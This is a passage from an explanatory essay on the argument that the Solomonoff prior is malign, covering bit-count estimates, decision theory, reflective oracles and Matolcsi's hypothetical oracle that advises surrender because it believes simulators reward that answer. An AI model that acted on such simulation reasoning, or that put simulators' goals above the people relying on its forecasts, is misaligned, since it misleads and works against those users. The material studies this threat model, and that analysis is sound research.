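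The ranges are very wide. Each is a 50% interval for the estimate Cohen thought he would reach after an hour alone, writing out his reasoning, not for the true length. The total range in the table adds the lower ends and the upper ends, which would be appropriate only if the five items rose and fell together. Cohen did say that the ranges were fairly correlated. If every item, including the direct program, were at its lower end, the direct program would be 29 bits shorter than the attackers' total. If every item were at its upper end, it would be 177 bits shorter. But if the attackers' items were at their lower ends and the direct program were at its upper end, the attackers' total would be 53 bits shorter.

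### Christiano's objection to the comparison

Christiano thought Cohen was comparing the wrong things. In Cohen's table, the direct program can search many universes for what it needs, while the attackers have to arise in one universe and guess how an unrelated read-out rule works. Christiano proposed a program that also searches many universes, but looks for patterns that inhabitants could make deliberately. It might print the sequence that appears most often or the one encoded in the highest-energy experiments.

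On this view, the first three items in the table should be replaced by the length of the shortest such search. The comparison is then between describing an important predictor and describing the most easily specified pattern that a civilisation could make. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the pattern would be easier to describe, and had trouble imagining a version of Cohen's direct program without a simpler counterpart that a civilisation could exploit.

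Christiano also questioned the last two items. Together they take 20 bits, which means that only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior. He found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. A program that searches for patterns made mostly by civilisations trying to influence the prior could also largely skip the fourth item, because the civilisations it found would already have decided to try.

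Cohen agreed that searching for messages would save many bits compared with his first three items, but said the program would also have to combine several messages or decide which takes precedence, and then turn a physical pattern into bits. He added that a narrower category can have a shorter description than a broader one. For example, "prime number" is probably simpler to specify than "number with fewer than six factors". He tentatively guessed that the descriptions of a search for attempted messages and a search for important data streams would differ in length by no more than about 8 to 15 bits.

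Suppose the difference favours messages by the full 8 to 15 bits. If the direct program takes 30 bits, the search for messages takes 15 to 22. Adding Cohen's 20 bits for the inhabitants' decisions gives 35 to 42, so the direct program is still shorter. Christiano suggests that the search can skip the fourth item entirely, which is the 15-bit estimate of how often civilisations would want to do this. The attackers would then need only 20 to 27 bits and would have the shorter description, so on these figures the result depends on that estimate.

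### Why a small probability of acting costs so little

The attackers can also use fewer resources by acting in only some histories. Acting with a probability of 1% adds $\log_2 100$, or about 7 bits, to the attack's effective description length, however long the program is.

Cohen warned against treating such extra bits as negligible just because a whole universe takes many more bits to describe. The outcome depends on the difference between the two descriptions' lengths, and 7 bits could reverse a small difference. A larger difference in the attackers' favor makes the attack hard to rule out. Christiano argues that if the attackers' program is $X$ bits shorter than its rival, anyone who expects the rival to dominate must explain why the probability that the inhabitants act would be below $2^{-X}$.

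If the attackers would have $r$ times their rival's weight by always acting, then acting with probability $p$ gives them a share of

$$\frac{rp}{1+rp}$$

When $rp$ is large, the share is close to 1, which is why halving an advantage of 1,000 to 1 barely matters.

Suppose that the inhabitants would lose as much by always acting as they would gain from complete control of the prediction, and that they value partial control in proportion to their share. With $r=1{,}000$, their best choice is to act with a probability of about 3%. They give up 5 bits of their 10-bit lead, but keep about 97% of the control and take only 3% of the loss. With $r=1$, their best choice is never to act.

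### Few simple universes and many complex targets

There are far fewer short programs than long ones. The post that proposed the conditional strategy raises the objection that a few simple universes therefore can't threaten many complicated ones, and a commenter there thought this was still unanswered.

Suppose there are $2^{100}$ targets in a large class, and the honest hypothesis for each takes 100 bits. An attacker hypothesis whose universe and channel take 60 bits can divide its weight among $2^{40}$ targets and still match the weight of the honest hypothesis for each. There are at most $2^{60}$ programs of 60 bits. If one in a million of them contains attackers, there are at most about $2^{40}$ attacker hypotheses, which can cover about $2^{80}$ targets, or one in a million. Using more channels in each universe doesn't change this much, because each universe has only a few places with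 short descriptions.

The post's answer is that attackers don't choose their targets at random. A universe in which someone runs an agent like AIXI that has great influence over the future should attract far more attention than an ordinary complicated universe. If no more than one target in a million is worth influencing, the attackers in the example can cover all of them. This is the same condition as for the anthropic update, that the attackers' share of the prior must be larger than the share of sequences that are important. The commenter remained very sceptical that selecting for universes shaped by agents could save enough bits, and no one in the discussion calculated either share.

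Another commenter suggested that the attackers wouldn't need to divide their weight if the target is AIXI, because they could infer from its actions which universe they were dealing with.

This helps less than it seems. AIXI's design and past observations determine its actions. Suppose two targets in different universes run the same version of AIXI, and one will first observe a 0 and the other a 1. Both start with the same action, so the inhabitants can't tell which target they are predicting for. If they answer 0, their program drops out of the second target's sum. If they toss a coin, they lose one bit at both targets.

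The same holds at every later step. As long as the inhabitants have answered correctly, the next action is what that version of AIXI would do after those answers, so it contains no further information about the universe. For any one version of AIXI, the weights that an attacker hypothesis gives to all possible observation histories add up to no more than its total weight. One attacker can target several agents without dividing its weight among them only if their actions differ before their observations do, for instance because they use different universal machines. The input channel saves the attacker the bits needed to tell such agents apart, but the attacker still needs bits to specify which universe surrounds a given kind of agent.

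### A real universe and its simulations

The attackers discussed so far write the target's data into a channel. They could also build a copy of the target's surroundings, which the read-out rule would find the same way it finds the original. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a comparison like this by Wei Dai, who assumes that Adversaria and Predictoria have the same deterministic laws but possibly different initial conditions. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each something like a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events.

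In Wei Dai's notation, $P$ stands for the shared laws, $IC$ for initial conditions and $Ptr$ for a pointer to the place where the data come from. The programs for the real Predictoria and for one simulation have lengths of

$$K(P)+K(IC_P\mid P)+K(Ptr_P\mid\ldots)$$

$$K(P)+K(IC_A\mid P)+K(Ptr_{Sim}\mid\ldots)$$

The term for the laws is the same in both lines, and Adversaria's simulators and nanobots add nothing to the second because they arise from the laws and initial conditions. Wei Dai therefore expects each simulation to have roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, so together the simulations far outweigh it. This requires a civilisation at Predictoria's stage to be fairly likely to become one like Adversaria, though Wei Dai thinks the number of simulations makes up for it if many don't.

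A commenter on the post denies that running a trillion simulations gives a civilisation a trillion times the weight of running one. Whether it does depends on how the pointers work. No pointer can be the beginning of another, so the combined weight of all pointers into one universe can't exceed 1. If a pointer names one of $10^{22}$ planets by its coordinates, it takes about 73 bits, and a trillion reconstructed planets have a trillion times the weight of one. But suppose the pointer to the real Predictoria is a 30-bit description, such as "the first planet with computers". A trillion simulations can't all have 30-bit pointers, because their combined weight would be about a thousand. They can outweigh the real planet by at most about a billion to one, even if every pointer into Adversaria leads to a simulation. If a rule searches for simulated planets and then picks one at random, extra copies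 add no weight, because they divide the same total.

### Wyeth's obstacles

For Wyeth, the question is whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than a pointer to the particular planet and predictor in Predictoria. He first rejected the attack because Adversaria's inhabitants have to find that planet too. He changed his mind because they search only for decision-makers, while the universal prior also allows for data from inside a star or from a random cloud of dust. The attackers' hypothesis therefore doesn't have to include most of the pointer.

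But Wyeth also gives a reason why this advantage can't be large. Intelligent life eventually spreads throughout Adversaria, so a program that contains Adversaria's physics needs few extra bits to define intelligence. An honest program could include that physics only to define intelligence, then use the definition to find the predictor in Predictoria. It would have to specify Adversaria's physics, as the attackers' program does, but the attackers wouldn't control its output. Like Cohen's direct program, it limits how much shorter the attackers' program can be than the shortest honest one.

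In April 2025, Wyeth listed further requirements for the attack. Adversaria has to be simple and evolve intelligent life by itself. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use that description to locate the predictor directly, and Adversaria would be unnecessary. Life also probably has to evolve quickly, a point Wyeth credits to Abram Demski. Specifying a typical moment around tick $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits, which could cancel the attackers' whole advantage. Xu's suggestion of starting at a round number could work if the inhabitants still control their channel at that moment. A rule that starts when intelligent life appears would avoid the timing problem, but it would need the explicit description of intelligence.

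Several of Wyeth's obstacles reduce $f$ rather than lengthen the description of the physics. Adversaria's inhabitants need enough computing power and an interest in other universes, and Wyeth suspects that this interest may be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations that have the same idea, but beings in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

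Predictoria has to meet conditions too. It must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's people or machines must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth doesn't expect Adversaria to start far ahead of the alternatives, and he thinks it would lose weight as the data accumulate. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't manipulated "in practice", though he finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

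### What nobody has measured

No one has written a program for a universe and shown that it produces a civilisation. The Game of Life has very short rules and can carry out any computation, but this doesn't show that life would evolve in it from a simple starting pattern. Without such a program, the 18 bits for the emergence of inhabitants and Christiano's two to four machine states are both guesses.

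Nobody has derived the lengths of the read-out rules, the length of a direct program for the anthropic update, or the share of the prior's weight on important predictions. The fraction of civilisations that would attempt the scheme depends on motives that nobody has observed.

Writing the programs would only partly settle which hypothesis has the shorter description. A working program puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, but description length is uncomputable, so no general method can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. To prove that the attackers win, someone would need a short attack program and a proof that every honest program is longer. To prove that they lose, someone would need a short honest program and a proof that the attackers' programs have less total weight.

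## Whether a deterministic program can attack an uncomputable predictor

The length of an attacker hypothesis matters only if the inhabitants of a program can attack anything. The comments on the post that proposed the conditional strategy against AIXI include two objections to the idea that they can. One is that AIXI and all the programs it weighs are deterministic, so nobody inside those programs can choose to attack. The other is that AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody inside a Turing machine can outwit it.

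### Choice in a deterministic universe

A commenter found the word "attack" confusing because AIXI is deterministic, and added that an agent with free will can't live in a universe that Solomonoff induction uses. A program's code and input tape determine everything it prints. If the hundredth bit it prints is a 0, then 0 is its correct output, so it's hard to see what the inhabitants could have corrupted.

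Another commenter replied with a link to Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Physics* (2008). Yudkowsky argues that a person is part of physics, and that the person's desires and plans are among the physical processes that produce the future. He traces the worry that physics leaves us nothing to do to the mistake of treating "me" and "physics" as rival causes. Nobody wonders whether a hand picked up a cup or the fingers and thumb did it instead. The same question about a person and the person's atoms seems deeper only because we can't see atoms making up a thought as we can see fingers making up a hand.

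Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky suggests the name "Requiredism" for his stronger view that choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world that someone controls. For example, people who plan to put iron on the Moon can succeed only if their plans reliably lead to rockets and the rockets reliably fly to the Moon.

An attack only requires choosing an action by comparing what different actions would lead to, and a deterministic program can do that. A chess program always plays the same move given the same position and settings, but it finds that move by comparing the results of different moves. Inhabitants of a Game of Life universe could likewise compare what different output bits would achieve and write the bit that serves them best. If freedom requires real chance, the inhabitants aren't free, but they still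 make the comparison and the bit still depends on it. They also couldn't tell from the inside that they weren't free, because bits that the program reads late from its tape look like chance events to them.

### What harm to the target requires

Whether the inhabitants are free makes no difference to the target. Any bit a program prints is correct as that program's output, but the target is meant to predict the bits from its sensor. A heavily weighted program that prints a bit different from the sensor's misleads the target, even if the program simulates only a cloud of gas.

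The inhabitants could explain why a short program would fail at a damaging moment. As Xu argued, the program doesn't have to encode that moment, because the inhabitants work it out themselves. Their ability to plan therefore affects how much weight such programs have and how much damage their errors do.

If anything, AIXI's own determinism helps the attackers, because its formula allows only one action after any given history, apart from ties. An agent that sometimes chose at random would be harder to predict.

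### Influencing a computation without causing it

The inhabitants still need a reason to act, and determinism makes it hard to see what that reason could be. A program's output on a given tape is a mathematical fact that nobody can change, like the millionth digit of π. But the calculation that produces this output includes the inhabitants' own deliberation.

One commenter on nostalgebraist's post about the universal prior gives an example in which influence is straightforward. Suppose our universe were deterministic, ran on a very short program and had a centre we could reach by rocket. We could leave a plaque there directing readers to the cartoon SpongeBob. If aliens in another universe ran the program and looked at the centre at time step $10^{1000}$, they would find the plaque, provided it had lasted. We would have caused what they read, just as a letter writer causes what the recipient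 reads.

Christiano instead described to Cohen a case where nobody runs all the machines in the actual universal prior, and the people making the decision only reason about the prior and act on their best guess. The inhabitants' actions can't cause these people's conclusion, although a good reasoner's conclusion will still match what the inhabitants do.

Three theories of rational choice treat this case differently. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for, even what it doesn't cause. Logical decision theories treat a choice as settling the output of the agent's decision procedure wherever someone runs the procedure or correctly works out its result.

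Let $A$ be the event that the inhabitants write their message, and let $T$ be the event that the reasoner concludes that they do. If they value $T$ at $G$ and writing the message costs $c$, evidential decision theory tells them to write it when

$$\bigl[P(T\mid A)-P(T\mid \text{not }A)\bigr]\,G>c$$

If the reasoner is right with probability $a$ whatever they do, the difference in brackets is $2a-1$, which is 0.8 for a reasoner who is right 90% of the time. If $G$ is 1,000 times $c$, being right just over 50.05% of the time is enough. Causal decision theory instead considers how much the act would causally raise the probability of $T$. When nobody runs the program, that increase is zero, however accurate the reasoner is.

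Evidential and logical decision theory can also disagree. Suppose the reasoner looks only at a universe's laws and judges whether laws like these usually lead to civilisations that send messages. If the inhabitants are unsure of the answer, their own decision to send a message is evidence that the reasoner's answer is yes. Evidential decision theory counts that in favour of sending it. A logical decision theory does so only if their way of deciding is typical of such civilisations, because otherwise the reasoner would reach the same conclusion whatever they decided. Nostalgebraist similarly argues that when a target considers only how civilisations behave in general, a single civilisation gains nothing by announcing that it will follow through, because nobody is examining that civilisation individually.

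| | The target runs the program and reads its output | The target only reasons about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Reason to act | No reason to act |
| Evidential | Reason to act | Reason if the act is evidence about the target's conclusion |
| Logical | Reason to act | Reason if the conclusion depends on how the inhabitants decide |

The table assumes that influence is worth more than the effort of gaining it. Christiano acknowledged that neither he nor Cohen had dealt with this problem, and he expected it to be the main point of disagreement for many people. If only a few civilisations reason in a way that gives them a motive, the attackers carry less weight, and if none do, he said, the whole argument fails.

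### Checking whether a civilisation commits itself

Christiano also suggested how causal reasoners could have a motive. People thinking about the universal prior might simulate the early history of some civilisations, or particular individuals or algorithms, to see whether they commit to influencing predictions later. The result then affects what the simulators believe about the prior. Inhabitants who think they may be in such a simulation have an ordinary causal reason to commit, because doing so could change the simulators' beliefs. Christiano considers this in some sense the most robust version of the argument.

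The commitment has to be binding, because causal decision theory gives a civilisation no reason to carry out the plan once that civilisation is older than any history the target would simulate. The inhabitants would have to build something early on, such as machines that will write the sequence whether or not anyone still wants it. These machines would use resources even if nobody was checking, so the inhabitants would need to think a check likely enough to justify the effort. The target could remove the motive by never running such simulations, if the inhabitants could foresee this.

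Logical decision theories, which allow for influence without causation, can also give a reason not to attack. In the discussion of his post, nostalgebraist considered a scenario in which everyone lives in some program and uses the universal prior to work out which one. Potential attackers are then also potential victims. If they all reason alike, a civilisation that decides to manipulate others is in effect spending resources to ensure that others manipulate it. Reasoners who see this would leave the prior alone, so everyone could trust it.

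The other participant in that exchange replied that some predictors might be more naive, finding the universes with the most weight and acting on them without checking for anyone trying to deceive them. Such a predictor could be a victim without ever being an attacker, so the symmetry would fail. Nobody knows how common these predictors are, but if they are rare, attackers have little to gain.

The target's decision theory also affects the attackers' incentive. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* argued that attackers would imitate a target's observations only if they expected to influence it, so they would have no motive to attack a target that would never give in. Another commenter objected that the target can't easily refuse, because it sees manipulated beliefs as ordinary beliefs about the world. If its model suddenly predicts that nearly every available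 action leads to disaster, it needs another belief to justify ignoring that prediction, and that belief comes from the same prior. The first commenter replied using logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different result, but conceded that nobody has formalised them.

### Outwitting a predictor with unlimited power

A commenter objected that an agent inside a Turing machine could never out-think AIXI. The commenter argued that anyone who runs AIXI must have a halting oracle, a device that tells whether any given program will ever stop, and no Turing machine can do this for all programs. Exact AIXI may require more than a halting oracle. Such an oracle is enough to compute any function that some program can approximate in the limit, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI isn't limit computable.

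Suppose AIXI has all the computing power it needs, so it can calculate every bit that an attacker hypothesis will print, including the false one. This doesn't protect it, because it still doesn't know which program produces its data. As long as the attacker hypothesis and the honest hypothesis both fit the past data, AIXI's formula gives more weight to the shorter one. The inhabitants don't have to hide their plan from AIXI, because the formula doesn't reduce a program's weight for containing a plan.

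The same commenter pointed out that AIXI can predict only universes that a Turing machine can simulate, which excludes any that contain halting oracles. AIXI's own universe would have to contain at least such an oracle, so no program in the sum could describe that universe completely. The honest hypothesis can still exist if the sensor's data have a computable source, such as the weather. Once AIXI's actions affect the data, an environment program can read those actions from the shared tape, but it can't calculate what another AIXI in the same universe will do. The attackers are limited too, because their simulation of the target's universe has to leave out or approximate the same uncomputable parts.

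Uncomputability also doesn't rule out working out what happens in particular cases. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single method works for every program, but many particular programs are easy to settle. A program that prints 1 forever never stops. One that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes is harder to settle, because it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In reply to the objection, another commenter mentioned work on the prisoner's dilemma in which each player proves that the other will cooperate, although no general method could predict every possible player.

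The inhabitants need to know only a few things about the predictor. They can prove a lower bound on their own hypothesis's weight by writing down a program for it. They can't in general prove that no honest program is shorter, so they have to guess whether their hypothesis outweighs the honest ones. If the data come from a computable source, the predictor's forecasts converge on the true probabilities, so inhabitants who understand the source can roughly anticipate most of them without calculating the universal prior. If they guess badly, their hypothesis only loses some weight.

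### Nostalgebraist's question about approximations

Because the inhabitants can only work with approximations, nostalgebraist asked in 2024 what they are supposed to look for when they search other universes for someone who uses the universal prior. A Turing machine can't simulate an uncomputable universe, and people in a computable universe can use only a substitute that resembles the prior. The inhabitants' program is part of the universal prior, so they can influence it, but they may not understand it well enough to know which influence they want. They can understand the substitute, but nobody has shown that they can influence it.

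One difficulty is speed. To influence the substitute, the inhabitants' own program has to be one of those that the substitute runs. If they simulate a universe in which somebody uses it, their simulation eventually contains a copy of their own universe. That copy runs slowly, since they are also simulating all the irrelevant galaxies around it. Suppose they start the simulation at tick $T_0$ and the copy advances one tick for every $k$ ticks of their own time. When the copy reaches tick $R$, at which the read-out rule samples their channel, the inhabitants are already at tick

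$$T_0+kR>R$$

They would find that the sampling took place in their own distant past. Nostalgebraist allows that they might get ahead by reasoning about the copy without running every tick, for example by guessing that a channel will stay in use. He thinks deciding what to write there would be much harder, because it requires forecasting the distant future of the universe in which somebody uses the prediction.

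The loop affects only some of what the inhabitants have to work out. A camera's early recording usually doesn't depend on a predictor's later output, so they can calculate it without simulating the predictor. The loop arises when they try to predict how the target will react to a false forecast and what it will expect other programs to do. Those predictions only need to be right often enough to make the attack worth trying.

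Nostalgebraist also expects people who build a practical predictor to favour programs that run fast, which would count heavily against programs that simulate whole universes. He therefore thinks the inhabitants of those universes should not expect to find many predictors they could influence.

A commenter defended the usual practice of ignoring the approximation, arguing that competent inhabitants will come as close to the universal prior as they can, and that theorists often learn a lot from an ideal case before correcting for the details. Nostalgebraist answered with a comparison from applied mathematics. Although a small term causes only a small change in some problems, any nonzero value of the term changes the behaviour qualitatively in others, called singular perturbation problems. For instance, engineers who ignore the thin layer of slowed air next to an aeroplane's wing get the forces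 on the wing badly wrong.

Nostalgebraist suspects that the universal prior is a case of this kind. An ideal predictor contains programs whose inhabitants consult that same predictor, so the chain returns to its start after one step. With approximations, the inhabitants consult a cruder predictor, which contains programs whose inhabitants consult a still cruder one, and so on. He doesn't know whether this series converges.

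A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let each level add an error of $\varepsilon$ and multiply the error it inherits from the level below by $L$. With $n$ levels, the error at the top is

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\cdots+L^{n-1})$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $L$ is one half, the total stays below 2% no matter how many levels there are. If $L$ is 2, the total reaches 127% after seven levels, so the inhabitants know nothing useful about the predictor.

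The defender of the ideal case expects the errors to shrink and offers two analogies. The first is a chess program that models its opponent, who is modeling the program in turn. It can play well even if it assumes random moves at the deepest levels. The second compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts who advise a government. An expert can guess which signals the government trusts and where the others are weak without cloning the government or the other nine. Someone else objected that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to reason about all the others. The defender replied that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and that some people play such games better than others. Neither analogy gives a value of $L$ for the universal prior.

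### Oracles that answer questions about machines using them

Even with an oracle for the universal prior, the inhabitants can't compute the forecasts of a universal predictor for programs that use the oracle. Such programs can do things that ordinary programs can't, so a universal predictor for them must be stronger than the old one. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes how the problem repeats. A stronger oracle makes the new predictor's forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the class of programs again, and the best predictor for the enlarged class is uncomputable even with the stronger oracle.

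A reflective oracle avoids this sequence of ever stronger oracles. It answers questions about machines that may themselves consult the same oracle. A question consists of a machine $T$ with access to random bits, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether $T$ prints 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Write $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ for that probability when $T$ uses the oracle $O$. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, require that

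$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom in how it answers when $T$ might run forever without printing anything.

Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $r$, the machine prints 1 with probability $1-r$. When $r$ is less than one half, the machine is more likely to print 1, so the oracle must always answer "yes", which would make $r$ equal to 1. When $r$ is more than one half, the machine is more likely to print 0, so the oracle must always answer "no", which would make $r$ equal to 0. Only $r=1/2$ is consistent, so the oracle gives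 each answer with equal probability and the machine prints 1 half the time.

Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers without ever showing how close they are. The algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage $k$, it considers tables of rough answers to the first $k$ questions and checks each table by running the machines in those questions for $k$ steps. It extends the tables that pass to more questions with greater precision, and backtracks at dead ends. This result also shows that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles, because a machine that could use one to solve the halting problem could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite with certainty, which is impossible.

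The original purpose was to let players in a game reason about one another. If each player runs the other's program to predict the next move, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither simulation finishes. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability to what the other players actually do, which is difficult to arrange when everyone is a good reasoner. Leike and colleagues consider strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until a certain time or until the opponent defects, then always defect. The best reply to beliefs about these strategies is also in the set, but this is no longer true if the set includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

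*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. It shows that when players with such beliefs repeat a game they know, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, so that no player could do much better by changing strategy alone. Players can also come close to an equilibrium in games whose rules they have to learn, if they are modified to occasionally pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

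These results show that agents can reason about one another indefinitely without contradiction. They apply only partly to the attack, because players in a game observe the results of each other's moves and learn from them, while inhabitants under Solomonoff induction never receive feedback. A civilisation in an ordinary Turing machine also has no reflective oracle. It could run the algorithm that approaches one, but couldn't tell when an answer had become reliable.

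### What a reflective predictor would change

If the target's universe and the inhabitants' universe had access to the same reflective oracle, nostalgebraist's loop would close. Christiano noted that we could then talk literally about simulations of the civilisations instead of abstract reasoning about them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a version of AIXI whose possible environments include other agents of the same kind. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* favours this version because the agent's real environment can be among its hypotheses, and because it can be approximated by an algorithm that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. But the agent still has unlimited computing power.

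Kusum constructs a sequence predictor, $\xi^O$, that is one of the hypotheses it weighs. Any computable rule for revising its forecasts then gives another hypothesis in the class. For example, one such hypothesis could forecast as $\xi^O$ does until step 1,000 and then assign the bit 1 a probability of 99%. Describing this hypothesis takes only the bits needed to describe the revision, plus a constant.

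This looks like a very cheap treacherous turn, but it gives attackers little influence. If a hypothesis $\nu$ starts with weight $w_\nu$, its share of the forecast after data $x$ is

$$\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{\xi^O(x)}$$

While $\nu$ copies $\xi^O$, the two probabilities are equal, so the share remains $w_\nu$. A 40-bit hypothesis of this kind would have a share of about $2^{-40}$ when it deviated. To gain weight, attackers must predict the target's data better than the predictor does, as the anthropic update might allow them to. Access to the target's forecasts alone doesn't give them this advantage.

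Commenters on nostalgebraist's post also debated whether inhabitants could send a message through a reflective oracle. One argued that a civilisation that can see a forecast of its own behaviour may do the opposite, in which case the only consistent forecast is random noise. If the civilisation instead does whatever the oracle predicts, several forecasts are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle gives. For example, a machine that prints 1 exactly when the oracle predicts that 1 is more likely than 0 has three consistent solutions: it always prints 1, it always prints 0, or it tosses a fair coin.

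The reply was that narrowing the possibilities to a few consistent forecasts still provides a lot of information. If there are $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two consistent forecasts, only one of the 100 bits of uncertainty remains. The sceptic accepted that players in ordinary games can often predict one another even though each one's choice depends on the other's, but wanted a formal model before going further.

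The attackers' plan doesn't seem to require the paradoxical case. They want the target to predict the bit they write, so they have no reason to contradict a forecast of their own output. Their bit misrepresents only the target's sensor, which is somewhere else. Noise would become a problem if several groups tried to outguess one another, or if the target changed its behaviour to contradict whatever it predicted the attackers would write.

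### Which predictor the inhabitants would attack

Nostalgebraist's question also applies to the target. Anyone who wants to use Solomonoff induction in a computable universe has to choose an approximation. When critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, defenders reply that different versions almost surely converge as data accumulate. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, defenders point to computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these approximations need not converge, so they lack a property that makes the original attractive.

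The proof uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor $p$ whose probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to 1, the construction gives a sequence that starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if $p$ gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. After the first bit, $p$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so the probability it gives to the first $n$ bits is at most $2^{-(n-1)}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The sequence is computable because $p$ is. If the shortest program that prints it has 10,000 bits, someone who follows the universal prior makes at most 10,000 wrong guesses about it, while $p$ never learns to predict it.

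Each computable approximation therefore rules out at least one computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Neth gives the example of a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. For this predictor, Putnam's construction produces an endless row of zeros, to which another computable predictor could assign probability 1. When one predictor rules out something to which another assigns positive probability, the second must also assign positive probability to their predictions diverging until they differ as much as possible. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would prevent this, but it would also make them share an assumption about the world that the universal prior was designed not to make.

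Even if someone proved that attackers hold 99.9% of the universal prior's weight at an important decision, this wouldn't show that they hold a large share of the weight in any approximation in use. Two approximations of the same prior might give them very different shares, and more data might not bring the two approximations closer together. The inhabitants would have to guess which approximation the target uses, as they already have to guess which universal machine it uses.

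Uncomputability does not protect a predictor that uses a computable approximation of the universal prior. Inhabitants with enough computing power could run that predictor themselves and see exactly how it would respond to their output. The objection that inhabitants of a Turing machine cannot simulate the predictor applies only to the exact universal prior, which nobody in a computable universe can use.

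Christiano's version doesn't depend on a numerical approximation, because the people in it only reason about the exact prior and act on their conclusions. They could be manipulated without computing any probabilities if they became convinced that attackers control the prediction and that they should act on the prediction anyway. To reach that conclusion, they would have to estimate the attackers' weight by argument. Cohen and Christiano tried to do this but couldn't agree on which hypothesis is shorter.

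## Whether expecting to be simulated is an error or a correct inference

To the predictor being targeted, an attacker hypothesis is a belief about where its data come from. A predictor that gives such a hypothesis 99.9% of the weight expects its observations to come from a place that somebody controls and may soon interfere with. If sound reasoning leads to that belief, "manipulation" seems the wrong word for it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth explains that he used to hold this view. He thought that reasoning with the universal prior was sound, so its probabilities should track reality. On that view, if the prior predicts that simulators will interfere, people should expect that too, and there is no attack.

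Whether a predictor is right to believe it is being simulated depends on what the attackers build. They could run copies of the target and feed each copy the original's data until the attackers choose to interfere. The belief is then true for every copy and false for the original, and none of them can tell which it is. But attackers can influence Solomonoff induction without running copies. If they write a camera's recording into a cell of their own universe, the program that prints the cell has the same weight whether or not anyone reads the cell. If nobody does, no predictor gets its data from the attackers, and every predictor that believes it is being simulated by them is wrong.

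### An oracle that reasons its way into a simulation

David Matolcsi argues that the pressure from simulators doesn't depend on the universal prior at all. His example, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), is an oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the most likely observable result of a decision. Humanity has to choose between fighting its alien neighbours and giving them territory. It asks how likely its President is to approve of the outcome ten years later under each option. By any ordinary calculation, war would go better. The oracle recommends giving in, by an argument that one can set out as follows:

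1. The oracle reports how likely each observable result is from its own point of view, and people act on the report.
2. Simulating an oracle at an important decision takes few resources, so simulated oracles with these observations far outnumber real ones.
3. Many of the simulators want to influence real oracles. They show the oracle a satisfied President if it gives the answer they favour, and a dissatisfied one otherwise.
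4. The oracle can estimate which answer the simulators are more likely to favour.
5. The oracle therefore expects approval to follow the simulators' favoured decision, and it says so.
6. A real oracle with the same observations reasons the same way, so the simulators get the decision they want outside their simulations.

In the story, human values are unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values are more common, so the oracle concludes that the simulators probably side with the aliens.

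Suppose, for illustration, that in the real world the President has a 90% chance of approving after a war and a 20% chance after a surrender, while in the simulations approval always follows surrender and never war. The oracle then forecasts a higher chance of approval after surrender than after war if it assigns the simulations a probability above about 41%. If it assigns them 99%, it forecasts a 0.9% chance of approval after war and a 99.2% chance after surrender.

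The most disputed step is inferring what the simulators want from the fact of being in a simulation. Commenters on both posts objected that simulators could have any values, so knowing that they exist doesn't help the oracle choose an answer. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence could run simulations of its own and learn at least something about the distribution of values. In the example, an oracle that is 99% sure it is in a simulation favours surrender if just over 50.35% of the simulators do. At 60% confidence, about 73% of them would have to favour it. Matolcsi also argues that all simulators share an interest in people handing power to an AI that works out what the various simulators want and serves them. Wyeth answers the same objection by suggesting that there may be only one universe like Adversaria, or that the values found in such universes may have something in common.

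Matolcsi thinks the standard argument that we probably live in a simulation is fairly strong, but has low confidence in the rest, including the claim that most simulations of an oracle would exist to influence other oracles.

### The oracle and the farmer

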